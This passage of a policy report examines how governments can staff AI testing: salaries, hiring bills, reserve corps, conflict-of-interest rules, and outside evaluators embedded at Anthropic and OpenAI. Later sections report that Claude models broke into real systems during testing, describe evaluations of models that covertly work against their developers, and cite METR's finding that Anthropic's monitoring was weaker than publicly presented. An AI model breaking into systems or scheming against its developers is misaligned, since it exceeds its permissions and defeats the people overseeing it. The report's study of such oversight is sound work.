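The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), the British government's AI testing body, also pays far less than frontier developers do. In 2025 it advertised technical jobs at £65,000 to £145,000 a year, depending on experience. More than half of the top figure was a technical skill allowance added to an ordinary civil service salary. At $1.33 to the pound, £145,000 is about $193,000, slightly less than the General Schedule limit.

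The institute has nevertheless recruited from the developers. Its early senior staff included Geoffrey Irving, who had worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and Jade Leung, who came from OpenAI. Early access to new models, plenty of compute and a sense of public purpose probably made up for some of the lost income. This suggests that a government can hire good people without matching industry pay, though a few well-known appointments are little evidence of how long most employees stay.

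The European Union's AI Office had about 125 employees in 2025, including lawyers and policy staff as well as technical specialists. The European Commission has hired many of the specialists as contract agents, who can normally stay for no more than six years. The AI Office has wider powers to inspect models than either institute, but because of this limit it may have to keep replacing the people who know how to use those powers.

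### Proposals to hire more experts

The most ambitious American proposal would increase the number of well-paid experts more than their pay. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), a discussion draft, would let CAISSI hire as many technical experts as its budget allowed, at up to the Vice President's salary. NIST can already pay this much, but its authority to do so covers only 15 experts and ends in 2027. The draft would remove both limits. The part establishing CAISSI would expire after three years, but the change to NIST's powers would not, so NIST could keep paying high salaries.

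The draft would authorize $100 million a year for the centre from 2027 to 2029. The current appropriation is $15 million, according to the office of one of the draft's two sponsors (Office of Rep. Trahan, 2026). Congress would still have to appropriate the money each year. The centre could also charge fees to large frontier developers and the private bodies that audit them, so the companies would pay for some of the experts who check their work. These fees need not give the companies influence, because the centre would set them by public rule and a developer could not withdraw its money after an unwelcome finding. But a centre that relied on fees might lose income if a major developer failed or moved abroad.

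Federal pay could remain uneven under the draft. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Trahan's office says that the Labor Department could hire up to 20 AI experts, but at General Schedule grade 15, so its best candidates might prefer the testing centre. ArentFox Schiff's *House GAAIA Discussion Draft Proposes Federal AI Governance Framework* said in June that many observers thought the draft unlikely to pass.

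S.3952, a more modest bill that Senator Todd Young introduced in February 2026, would double NIST's positions for critical technical experts to 30 and extend its power to hire them until 30 December 2035. As of May, the website congress.wiki listed no action on the bill since its introduction. If it does not pass before the current Congress ends in January 2027, the next Congress will have about seven months to act before NIST's hiring power expires.

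AFPI proposes a new power to hire "Highly Qualified AI Experts", based on one the Pentagon already has for experts in other fields. The head of an agency, or its chief AI officer, could hire up to 20 people without following the normal procedures and pay them more than the usual salary range allows. This could help agencies outside NIST that need to understand AI, such as those responsible for power grids or medicines. But agencies could also bid against one another for the same people unless someone coordinated their offers.

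None of the bills would come close to matching industry pay. A software engineer who left a $500,000 job for NIST's maximum salary would take a 42% pay cut, compared with 61% at the General Schedule limit. The higher ceiling may be enough for someone who already wants to work in government but has a mortgage to pay, though it is unlikely to attract someone who cares mainly about money.

### What $10 million would buy

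If an agency pays each expert $253,100 and spends about $97,000 more on benefits, office space, equipment and recruitment, each expert costs about $350,000 a year. With $10 million, the agency could employ 28 experts for $9.8 million, leaving only $200,000 for compute and everything else.

In the earlier example of an agency with 21 days to test a model, 12 testers could do 180 person-days of work. A team of 28 could do 420, or 105 for each of the four risk areas. That is more than the 12 testers could do in 45 days. But with almost no money for compute, the larger team might have to run its tests on the developer's machines.

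If the agency matched the developers' $500,000 and kept its other costs the same, each person would cost about $597,000, so $10 million would pay for 16. Each would have to do as much useful work as 1.75 members of the cheaper team to justify the difference. A few people may do that much, such as someone who can design a test that nobody else has thought of. It is less likely that everyone who runs the tests, maintains the software and writes up the results would.

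Paying a few people more is fairly cheap. If S.3952 passed and NIST filled all 30 places at the maximum salary, it would spend about $2.9 million a year more than if it paid those people the General Schedule limit. That is 19% of the testing centre's current $15 million, but only 3% of the $100 million in the House draft. If the salary ceiling rose without a larger budget, the centre would have to choose between paying staff more and hiring more of them, and either would leave less money for compute.

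### Evidence from agencies that pay more

Several US financial regulators set their own pay outside the General Schedule. The Securities and Exchange Commission, which oversees the stock market, gained this power only in 2002. About a third of its staff had left between 1998 and 2000, when law firms and banks were offering much higher pay. Departures fell after Congress allowed the agency to raise salaries. But the stock market boom had also ended, which made private jobs less attractive, so it is hard to tell how much of the drop came from higher pay.

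Legal authority to pay experts more does not by itself get them hired. In 2014 Congress allowed the Department of Homeland Security to create a separate personnel system for cybersecurity experts, with salaries well above the normal scale, but the department did not start hiring through it until November 2021. If an agency took that long to set up a similar system for AI testers, developers would release many generations of models in the meantime.

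OPM announced a newer programme, the US Tech Force, in December 2025 to place about 1,000 technologists in federal agencies for one or two years. According to Salvador and his co-authors, it received more than 35,000 expressions of interest in its first month. But Kupor (2026) writes in *Critical Pay, Critical Talent, and Critical Minerals* that the government had hired only about 200 people by early June. Many of those who expressed interest may have lacked the right skills, since doing so took almost no effort. Even so, choosing and processing candidates seems to have been a bottleneck, as well as pay. The Institute for Law & AI warns that federal hiring managers often lack the technical knowledge to judge AI specialists, and recommends money for recruiters who have it.

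Higher pay thus seems to help most where an agency already has interesting work, a budget and somebody who can recognize a good candidate. AFPI adds that many technical experts see government as slow and lacking in prestige. If that is right, a raise would attract fewer people than its supporters might expect, and some recruits would soon leave in frustration.

### Building skill or renting it

How long experts stay matters as much as how many an agency hires. Suppose each of the 28 people in the illustration needs six months to learn the agency's tools and tests. If they stay for four years on average, the agency must replace seven a year, and three or four are still learning at any time. If they stay for 18 months, it must replace about 19 a year, and about nine are still learning. The second team costs the same but has about six fewer fully trained members. It also loses more knowledge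 of earlier models, such as which test results later turned out to be misleading.

Tech Force goes further in borrowing experts from industry. Recruits can take leave from a private employer, become full-time government employees and keep their deferred pay, often in shares they will receive later. This removes a serious obstacle to recruitment, because AI experts may otherwise have to give up much of their wealth. But a tester who expects to return to a frontier developer, and whose savings rise with its share price, has a reason to test its models less strictly. Conflict-of-interest rules can keep the tester away from those models, but the government would then be paying for an expert who cannot work on some of the most important models and may also have an interest in finding faults in a rival's.

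Short stays have advantages too. Someone who worked on a frontier model last month may know about training methods that a civil servant of ten years has never seen. Former officials also take an understanding of government back to industry, and some may persuade their companies to cooperate with testers. The best arrangement is probably a permanent team large enough to design the tests, keep the records and make the final judgements, with visiting experts to keep it up to date. The permanent team is also needed to notice when a visitor's advice favours the visitor's employer.

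Higher pay for permanent staff is a better way to reduce dependence than higher pay for temporary staff from industry. Permanent staff who came from industry still have habits and friends from it, and they may return if they leave government. But they have less reason to please a former employer if the government offers them a career with promotion, interesting work and enough pay to stay.

### Calling in experts for a crisis

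The Institute for Law & AI proposes a way to get help from specialists the government could not employ full time. It argues that keeping hundreds of them on competitive salaries would cost too much, and that current pay ceilings would probably prevent it anyway. At $597,000 each, the cost in the earlier illustration, 300 specialists would cost about $179 million a year, nearly 12 times the testing centre's appropriation. Most of them might have little to do until a crisis, such as the theft of a model's weights or an AI agent copying itself across networks.

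The institute instead proposes a national reserve corps. The government would choose experts from companies, universities and nonprofits, give them security clearances in advance and train them together in regular exercises. In a crisis, it could call them up within days as special government employees, a status for temporary government workers. Members would receive pay and job protection similar to those of military reservists. The Energy Department, the Department of Homeland Security, NIST or the White House could run the corps.

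Setting up such a corps would take time, and the institute suggests several quicker steps. Agencies could list the AI skills and clearances their employees already have. They could also find out which current contractors have relevant expertise, write emergency clauses into future contracts, and sign "zero-hour" contracts that keep outside experts on call.

AFPI's proposed Tech Force Reserve is for more routine work. Its members could serve for up to 130 days a year and keep their private jobs. Congress would give the Pentagon $100 million to cover pay and security clearances for a trial. A tester who served the full 130 days would do more than half a normal year's work, so the reserve could supply a substantial part of an agency's everyday expertise. Many members would also be on a developer's payroll while they served.

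A crisis reserve has a better reason to accept people from industry. If criminals steal a developer's model and use it to attack hospitals, that developer's engineers probably know best how to detect and disable it. The government should accept their help, but ask someone else whether poor security at the company caused the theft. Recruiting from several developers, as well as universities and independent laboratories, would make it easier to separate these tasks.

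Companies may also refuse to release their best people when they need them most. The institute acknowledges this, and also that many AI experts in the United States are not citizens and so cannot get the usual clearances. Military-style job protection would stop an employer from dismissing a reservist who reported for duty, but it could not make a key engineer volunteer. The government would find out how dependable the reserve was only in an exercise or a real emergency.

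### Fellows whom someone else pays

Agencies can also borrow experts under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act, which allows universities, nonprofits and federally funded research centres to lend staff to the government and share the cost. AFPI wants agencies to use the Act more. Companies cannot take part, and the Institute for Law & AI suggests that Congress consider admitting those that employ AI security experts, with safeguards against undue influence. Admitting them could bring in valuable skills, but a frontier developer might then pay part of the salary of someone who advises the government on AI.

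Philanthropies already fund technology fellows in Washington. The Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit that places fellows in Congress and federal agencies, has received much of its money from Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker since renamed Coefficient Giving. Open Philanthropy's main funder, the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, was an early investor in Anthropic. Critics have argued that such programmes give too much influence over policy to one group of donors, who worry especially about catastrophic risks from AI. Supporters can reply that Congress and the agencies have few other ways to get technical advice, and that fellows work for the officials who chose them.

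A fellow with no financial tie to a developer can make an office less dependent on company lobbyists. But the philanthropy funding the fellows decides how many to support and what expertise to look for, and it can stop paying. An office that lets fellows do its technical work for years may never build a case for hiring its own staff.

S.3952 would regulate these arrangements without banning them. Before a fellow, consultant or contractor starts AI work under the bill, that person and the head of the agency would both have to sign a statement that the person will not perform "inherently governmental functions", meaning work that only officials should do. Each agency's inspector general would audit every year how many such people the agency used, what they did and who paid them, and the agency head would send the findings to Congress. The House draft would require similar statements.

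Disclosure would let Congress see whether a single donor or company supplies much of an agency's expertise. The ban on governmental functions is harder to apply. A fellow who designs a biology test and recommends a pass mark has made no official decision, but an official who does not understand the test will probably accept the recommendation. The safeguard works only if the agency has at least a few experts of its own who can disagree. Under the earlier assumptions, five would cost $1.75 million a year.

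## Cooling-off periods and conflict-of-interest rules

Many of the experts a government might hire have worked for a frontier developer, and many expect to work for one later. Conflict-of-interest rules are meant to keep these ties from affecting official decisions. For new officials, the rules mainly cover past employers and investments. An official may have to sell shares or stay out of decisions that affect a particular company, which is called recusal. When officials leave government, the rules usually impose a cooling-off period that limits whom they may contact or work for.

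Cooling-off periods and conflict-of-interest rules protect an agency from developers' influence, but they may leave it with fewer skilled people if the restrictions deter good candidates. They also do not give the agency compute or access to models.

### American rules on entry

Section 208 of *Title 18* of the U.S. Code, a federal criminal law, forbids executive branch officials to work personally and substantially on a matter in which they have a financial interest. The interests of a spouse, a minor child or a business partner also count, as do those of an organization that employs the official or is negotiating to hire them. According to the Office of Government Ethics' *5 C.F.R. Part 2640* (2016), the matter must have a "direct and predictable effect" on the interest. A government AI tester who owns OpenAI shares would normally have to sell them or not test OpenAI's models. A tester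 who starts discussing a job with Google would have to stop evaluating Google's models.

An agency can waive the rule in writing if it decides that the interest is too small to affect the official's work. The Office of Government Ethics can also exempt whole categories of minor interests. An agency can also waive the rule for part-time members of advisory committees if it decides that its need for their expertise outweighs the conflict.

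Section 208 does not cover loyalty to a former employer, so former employees of a developer can rule on the company's models once they have sold their shares and cut their financial ties. A separate ethics regulation partly fills this gap. For a year after leaving a company, an official should normally stay out of matters in which the company is a party, unless the agency gives permission. The period is two years if the company made an unusually large payment to the official on leaving. An official who breaks this regulation risks discipline rather than prosecution.

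Conflict-of-interest rules are harder to apply when an official owns shares in a rival of the company affected by a decision. An official with OpenAI shares might gain if the government delayed a model from Anthropic, but it may be difficult to show that the effect on OpenAI is direct and predictable.

### American rules on exit

Section 207 of Title 18 of the U.S. Code restricts what former officials may do for a new employer. Most of its bans cover contacting the government on someone else's behalf, and violating them is a crime.

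| Who | Length | What the person may not do |
|---|---|---|
| Any executive branch employee | Permanent | Try to influence federal officials or courts on a specific case the person worked on |
| Any executive branch employee | 2 years | Do the same for specific cases under the person's responsibility in the last year of service |
| People who worked on trade or treaty negotiations | 1 year | Use confidential information to represent or advise anyone on those negotiations |
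| Senior officials, including most with basic pay of about $197,220 or more in 2026 | 1 year | Seek official action from their former department on any matter |
| The Vice President, cabinet members and top White House staff | 2 years | Seek action from their former department or from top officials anywhere in the executive branch |
| Senators | 2 years | Seek action from anyone in Congress |
| House members and senior congressional staff | 1 year | Seek action from Congress or, for many staff, from their former office or committee |
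| Senior officials, members of Congress and senior congressional staff | 1 year | Represent or advise a foreign government or party seeking to influence US officials |

None of these bans stops a former official from taking a job with a developer. Elizabeth Kelly, the first director of the US AI Safety Institute (now CAISI), left in early 2025 and joined Anthropic the same year. The Department of Energy's *Post Employment QA for Non-Senior 2025* (2025) explains that former officials may also help a new employer behind the scenes, as long as no message to the government is attributed to them. A tester could therefore evaluate a Google model, join Google the next day, and coach its staff for their next meeting with CAISI. Other laws would still forbid the tester from revealing a rival's secrets.

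The permanent ban also applies only to cases that involved specific parties, such as a contract with one company or an investigation of it. An official who wrote a hacking test for every developer's models could leave and immediately lobby on that test, unless the official was senior enough to fall under the one-year ban.

The one-year ban matters more as pay rises because it applies only to staff at or above a set salary. The General Schedule's ceiling is just below that salary, so the ban would not cover most testers, but it could cover NIST's better-paid critical technical experts. An agency can ask for a waiver for positions like these if the ban makes recruitment too hard and lifting it would not give anyone unfair influence.

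Section 207 also lets former officials give the government purely scientific or technological information through procedures the agency accepts. This helps when a former tester is the only person who understands an old result. But a developer's argument that its model is safe often consists of technical information, and it may be hard to tell when an explanation becomes lobbying.

Presidents have sometimes added stricter rules through ethics pledges. President Trump's first-term pledge barred appointees from lobbying their former agencies for five years, though he revoked it just before leaving office. Sludge's *Revolving Door* (2026) reports that he cancelled President Biden's two-year version on the first day of his second term and did not bring back his own. It describes someone who worked in the West Wing in April and had registered to lobby for a lithium mine by July. Trump also promised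 in 2023 to ban officials from taking jobs at companies they had regulated. PolitiFact rated the promise "Stalled" in early 2026.

### British and European rules

Britain and the EU can delay or forbid new jobs for former ministers and officials. Under British rules, senior officials and former ministers are expected to seek approval for new jobs for up to two years after leaving government. Junior staff may also need approval if a job is closely related to their government work. The reviewer can approve the job, set conditions or require a waiting period. Former ministers and the most senior civil servants normally may not lobby the government for two years.

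In October 2025, the British government abolished the committee that reviewed the most sensitive job moves by former ministers and officials. The prime minister's independent adviser on ministerial standards now reviews former ministers' new jobs, the Civil Service Commission reviews those of the most senior officials, and departments handle the rest. Breaking the rules is not a crime. A former minister who seriously breaks them may have to repay severance money, but in most cases the main sanction is bad publicity.

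Rishi Sunak, who set up UK AISI as prime minister, became a paid adviser to Microsoft and Anthropic in October 2025, about 15 months after leaving office. The old committee approved both roles on the condition that he not lobby the British government for the companies until two years after he left office. Section 207 would have placed a similar restriction on a former US cabinet member.

Under the EU's Staff Regulations, officials must report any job they plan to take within two years of leaving. If the job relates to their last three years of service and could conflict with the institution's interests, the institution can forbid it or set conditions. Former senior officials also face a 12-month ban on lobbying their old colleagues about matters they were responsible for. These powers could stop the behind-the-scenes coaching that American law allows. But the European Ombudsman reviewed 100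 cases in an inquiry that ended in 2022 and found that the Commission rarely forbade a move.

When they join, British civil servants must declare relevant shareholdings and follow their department's instructions about keeping or selling them. EU institutions must check candidates for conflicts before hiring them, and officials may not hold an interest in a company under their institution's authority if it could impair their independence. A separate 12-month check applies to outside experts. The British and EU rules leave more to the employer's judgement than section 208 does, so they are easier to adapt or relax for a scarce specialist.

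### The Collin Burns case

In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and most recently at Anthropic, to lead CAISI. Within days the department replaced him with Chris Fall, who directed the Energy Department's Office of Science during Trump's first term.

The *Washington Post* reported that officials asked Burns to resign. They did so after the White House realized he had worked for Anthropic, according to a summary of the *Post*'s account in the trade publication MeriTalk. Anthropic was then in a dispute with the administration. It had refused to give the Pentagon unrestricted use of its technology, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had declared the company a risk to the military's supply chain.

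*Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026) reports the Commerce Department's account, in which Burns was still going through onboarding when the department selected Fall. An official thanked Burns for his willingness to serve and said the department had decided to go in a different direction. A spokesman praised Fall's scientific leadership but did not mention Anthropic in the statement Mitchell quotes.

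The accounts differ on whether Burns had taken up the post. MeriTalk describes him as a director who resigned, while the department describes a change of plan before he had properly started. The department gave no reason for the change. The *Post*'s explanation fits the timing of the dispute with Anthropic, and the department's account could be accurate about the paperwork but leave out the motive.

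If the *Post* is right, the White House did not apply anything like a conflict-of-interest rule. Such a rule would have treated Burns's time at OpenAI the same as his time at Anthropic, and would have let him resolve the conflict by selling any shares and staying out of Anthropic's cases for a year. Recusal would have been awkward for a director, since Anthropic had just built Mythos, one of the models the centre most needed to understand, but a deputy could have made those decisions. Meanwhile, Mitchell notes, the National Security Agency was reportedly using Mythos.

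Fall resigned in July after three months. A Commerce official told Axios' *Scoop* that the appointment had always been temporary, and NIST's director, Arvind Raman, took over as acting head. Nobody can know whether Burns would have stayed longer or treated Anthropic fairly. But other researchers at AI companies may now worry that if they leave a well-paid job for one in government, they could lose the new job because of a political dispute involving their old employer. With a published rule, they would at least know beforehand what they had to give up.

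### Evidence from other regulators

Researchers have studied whether the prospect of a job in industry makes lawyers, patent examiners and other officials more lenient, and have found conflicting results.

*The Revolving Door and the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes* (deHaan, Kedia and colleagues, 2015) traced the careers of 336 Securities and Exchange Commission lawyers who worked on 284 civil cases about misleading company accounts between 1990 and 2007. Overall, the lawyers who later joined private law firms got tougher results, judged by measures such as the share of investors' losses they recovered and whether they named the chief executive as a defendant. Their results should have been weaker if they had gone easy on defendants to win jobs. The study also found some signs of leniency within smaller groups of lawyers. However, the most able lawyers probably both win more cases and get more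 job offers, so the tougher results may come from ability rather than ambition.

Tabakovic and Wollmann reached the opposite conclusion in *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?* (2018). They studied US patent examiners, many of whom leave for law firms that file patent applications. The patent office assigns applications without much regard to which firm filed them, so the researchers could compare how different examiners treated similar work. Examiners approved over 10% more applications from the firms that later hired them. They were also more lenient towards other firms that might have hired them, which suggests that they wanted to please possible employers. Other inventors later cited the patents from these lenient decisions less often, a sign that the inventions were weaker.

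These findings probably differ because the employers want different things. A law firm that defends companies against the commission needs people who can build a strong case, and an official can demonstrate that skill by winning cases. A firm that files patent applications benefits directly from each approval, and an examiner makes many small decisions in which slight leniency is hard to detect.

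Lucca, Seru and Trebbi (2014) found that more US banking regulators left for the private sector when enforcement was intense. They suggest that strict and complicated rules make a former regulator's knowledge more valuable. This does not look like a reward for leniency, but an official who understood it might prefer complicated rules to good ones.

*Closing the Revolving Door*, by Kalmenovitz, Vij and Xiao, uses payroll records for millions of federal employees to study the one-year contact ban in section 207. The ban starts at a certain salary, so officials who want to keep their future job options open have a reason to stay just below it. The paper finds an unusual concentration of salaries just below the threshold, mainly in agencies with broad regulatory powers and frequent dealings with high-paying industries. It estimates that about a third of the regulators near the threshold in those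 agencies gave up around 5% of their potential pay to avoid the ban. These officials also issued fewer rules, and the rules they issued cost companies less.

The clustering of salaries just below the ban's threshold is good evidence that future jobs influence officials' choices, because there is little other reason for it. It is weaker evidence that the ban improves regulation, since officials who want industry jobs may have favoured lighter rules anyway, and rules that cost less may be better.

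AI testing resembles both the lawyers' work and the examiners'. Developers employ people to find dangerous flaws, so a government tester who finds one that others missed shows a skill they would pay for. But officials who decide whether a score is low enough for release are more like the patent examiners. Because there are only a few frontier developers, these officials may also expect to apply later to the company whose model they are judging. Section 208 would require recusal only once job talks had begun, and the patent study suggests that officials may become lenient well before then. A cooling-off period is therefore easier to justify for people who decide whether a model passes than for people who look for its flaws.

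### What a ban costs an official

Suppose an official earns $250,000 a year and a frontier developer offers her $1 million. If the law bars her from working for any developer for a year and she takes another job at $250,000, the ban costs her $750,000. If she took a job outside the AI industry at $600,000, she would lose $400,000. If she earned nothing, she would lose the full $1 million.

A one-year ban on contacting her former agency costs much less because she can start the new job at once. She loses only the amount by which the developer lowers its offer because she can't speak to her old colleagues. This might be nothing for an engineer, but it could be substantial for a lobbyist. *Revolving Door Lobbyists* (Blanes i Vidal, Draca and Fons-Rosen, 2012) found that lobbyists who had worked for a US senator lost 24% of their revenue when that senator left office. If contacts made up the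 same share of this official's value to the developer, the ban would cost her $240,000.

People will weigh these costs before accepting a government job. Someone who plans to return to industry after four years might spread the $750,000 over that time, at $187,500 a year, so a $250,000 salary would feel like $62,500. That annual loss is almost twice the $95,100 that NIST's special pay authority can add to the General Schedule limit, so a government that raised pay and banned later employment could attract fewer applicants than before.

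### Keeping experts while limiting conflicts

The main objection to these rules is that they shrink a pool of experts that is already small. An agency that excluded everyone from industry would be independent but might not understand its own results.

Some evidence for this comes from American state regulators of electricity and telephone companies. *Revolving Door Laws and State Public Utility Commissioners* (Law and Long, 2011) compared states that restricted these regulators' later jobs with states that did not. Regulators in the restricted states moved to private employers less often, as lawmakers had intended, but they also had less expertise and served shorter terms. States chose whether to pass these laws, so other differences between them may explain part of the result.

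Governments could make an employment ban less costly for officials by paying them while it lasts. The EU does something similar for former commissioners, who can receive 40% to 65% of their basic salary for up to two years. AI companies also pay people to wait before changing jobs. *Business Insider* reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind had kept some departing British staff on its payroll for up to a year to stop them from joining a rival.

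The $10 million agency in the earlier illustration has 28 experts. If they stay four years on average, seven leave each year. Paying each of them $250,000 for a year's leave would cost $1.75 million, enough to employ five more experts. If they stayed only 18 months on average, about 19 would leave each year, costing $4.75 million, nearly half the budget. Paid leave therefore makes most sense for a few senior people. The official in the example would still lose $750,000, and a year away from the newest models could make her skills less valuable.

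Tax relief can make it easier for officials to sell shares when they enter government. Federal officials who must sell an investment to avoid a conflict can apply for a certificate that postpones the tax on their gains if they reinvest the money in government bonds or broad investment funds. For someone with $4 million in shares that cost almost nothing, this could postpone about $952,000 in federal tax at the top rate of 23.8%. The relief does not make up for future growth, so an official whose former shares later doubled in value would have missed another $4 million. It also excludes special government employees, and the Institute for Law & AI proposes giving members of its crisis reserve that status.

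Requiring testers to recuse themselves only from their former employers' cases would preserve more of an agency's expertise than excluding everyone from industry. Suppose six of the agency's 12 testers came from frontier developers, two each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. A rule against industry ties would remove half the team. With recusal, ten of the 12 could work on any given model from those companies.

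Recusal by company works less well when the people with ties to one company also share a speciality. If both former OpenAI employees belonged to the three-person biology team, one biologist would remain to test OpenAI's next model. The agency could recruit from several companies for each speciality, or borrow a biologist from a university for that test. Recusal also does little about decisions that affect every developer, such as where to set a pass mark. The permanent staff who make the final decision in those cases should have sold their shares and accepted a cooling-off period.

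## Nonprofit and academic evaluators admitted by the companies

A government that is short of testers can also learn from what outside evaluators publish. Several nonprofits and small companies specialize in studying frontier models, and since the autumn of 2026 some of their staff have worked inside the developers' offices. These evaluators can give officials information that would otherwise come only from the developer. But they have no legal right to enter, so the developer decides who comes in, what they see and, to varying degrees, what they may publish.

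The best-known evaluator is METR, a Californian nonprofit that measures how well models work on their own and whether they might act against their developers' wishes. Apollo Research, founded in London, looks for models that deceive their developers. The nonprofit Transluce builds tools for studying how models behave, and the company Goodfire analyses their internal workings. University researchers do similar work, usually with much less access.

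### How an invited evaluation works

The developer and the evaluator first agree on what to study, for how long and under what confidentiality rules. The question may be broad. For GPT-5, OpenAI arranged for outside teams to test, using their own methods, whether the model could work alone for long periods, scheme, plan laboratory experiments or attack computer networks. But an evaluator invited to study hacking may learn nothing about what the model knows about biological viruses.

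Until recently, outside evaluators often received a nearly finished model shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing at that stage could not have caught the Hugging Face breach, which arose much earlier in development. Embedded evaluators work inside the company for weeks or months, and the developer opens some of its systems to them, giving them access closer to an employee's.

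After testing, the evaluators send a draft to the developer, which checks it for mistakes and secrets. The evaluators then publish what remains. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) cites a person familiar with past reviews, who said that what companies consider crucial intellectual property can overlap with what a reader needs to judge a model's risk. For example, knowing how much compute a training run used might help a rival copy the method, but it also helps an official estimate how capable the model is.

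Preparing for an outside evaluation can uncover problems before the evaluator publishes anything. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) says the company searched about 141,000 test transcripts for cases in which its Claude models had broken into real systems, and disclosed three in July. In August, while assembling transcripts to share with METR, staff found a set that the search had missed, which contained a fourth incident. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other cases as serious.

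### The terms agreed in autumn 2026

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, promised to give outside evaluators lasting access similar to an employee's. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, made a similar promise on 12 September. Amodei said evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI also endorsed editorial independence. But Reuters reported in October that in private talks both companies had sought significant control over publication, because they worried the findings could reveal trade secrets.

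Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced an agreement with METR on 15 October. Six METR staff received company laptops, office space and internal tools roughly equal to those of Anthropic's own risk teams, and the company encouraged its employees to talk to them as they would to colleagues. Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes, but it can require redactions in narrow categories fixed beforehand, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

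OpenAI announced agreements with four organizations on 16 November. Each has a separate scope. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* allows OpenAI to redact confidential information and request delays in publication.

| Evaluator and host | What it studies | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risks, incidents and safety practices | Six staff with access similar to the company's risk teams | No veto; redactions in narrow categories |
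| Apollo at OpenAI | Whether models could covertly work against their developers | Six staff for four months; selected models, training data, records and employees | Two reports; redactions of confidential information |
| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in the company's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) | Versions of the model from that run, transcripts and monitoring records | Redactions and possible delay |
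| Transluce at OpenAI | The quality of OpenAI's own tests for deception and similar behaviour | Six weeks; a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally | Redactions; no results about internal-only models |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | The inner workings of models during training | Researchers using Goodfire's own software | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some public findings |

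Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the fullest account of such access terms, and states that the access is not comparable to an employee's. OpenAI must approve each member of the team and decides on any request for further access. Transluce will report what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. It may not publish results about internal-only models, which is a serious limit for governments because they know least about these models. The full findings will go to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, but not to any public authority.

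Under the terms quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Apollo may not publish what it learns from conversations with OpenAI employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it another way. If OpenAI declines to confirm a statement, Apollo can say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions. OpenAI may not ask for a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable.

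In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), critics said this fell well short of Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, said only two of the four organizations seemed able to talk to employees and none could read the company's internal messages. If an employee OpenAI has not approved contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve the company before any substantial conversation. OpenAI replied that evaluators can ask to speak to other employees, that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Transluce plans a more complete assessment in early 2027, but it and OpenAI have not settled the details.

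Anthropic's terms are clearly broader on paper, but both companies can change their terms when an agreement ends, and the White House has done little to prevent this. On 29 September, President Trump and six AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the accord is a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. Anthropic describes the relevant pledge as one to partner with independent external auditors or evaluators. A company could keep such a pledge by choosing a lenient evaluator or giving a strict one little access. OpenAI presented its November agreements as fulfilling the accord, and Mowshowitz finds this plausible even though he thinks the agreements break Altman's earlier promise.

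### METR's reviews of Anthropic

METR had been reviewing Anthropic's reports about its own risks for some time before it moved into the company's offices. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) examined the company's claim that, as of July 2026, its models posed a low risk of causing catastrophic harm through misalignment, that is, by pursuing aims their developer did not intend. METR published the review on 20 October but began it before the new agreement. The reviewers relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it but did neither, and METR made only minor changes after hearing the company's comments.

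The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right about the risk. They thought the models' limited capabilities were mainly what kept the risk down, rather than the company's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that its methods would have detected a higher risk. Their agreement therefore offers little reassurance about later models, which will be more capable.

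The internal report contained examples that the public version left out, and these led the reviewers to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Because of the review, officials now know that the public report makes the monitoring look stronger than it is, but they still cannot examine the examples and judge for themselves.

An earlier review, published by METR (2026) in May, was just as critical. It assessed Anthropic's argument that there was very little risk of a model automating research with catastrophic results. The argument relied partly on a staff survey. METR objected to the small sample and the wording of the questions, and found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR accepted the conclusion only because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model.

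Greater access revealed more but also led to more redactions. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic shared extensive private data about how much AI was speeding up its research. It reserved the right to redact any non-public information, not just the narrow categories in its October announcement. METR could state its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers move faster. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

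METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day, again agreed that the catastrophic risk was low. But it found that the company's July models had plausibly already crossed the early warning threshold for automated research. Governments need findings like this, and NPR reports that METR's work prompted calls for new regulation. But legislators who want to act on the finding must take much of METR's reasoning on trust, because they cannot see the information it is based on.

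These reviews are good evidence that an evaluator can publicly criticize the company that invited it and be invited back. They are weaker evidence about what would happen in a crisis, because METR agreed with Anthropic each time that the risk was low. Anthropic therefore has not yet had to decide whether to keep admitting an evaluator that says publicly that its main product is too dangerous to use.

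### The dismissals at OpenAI

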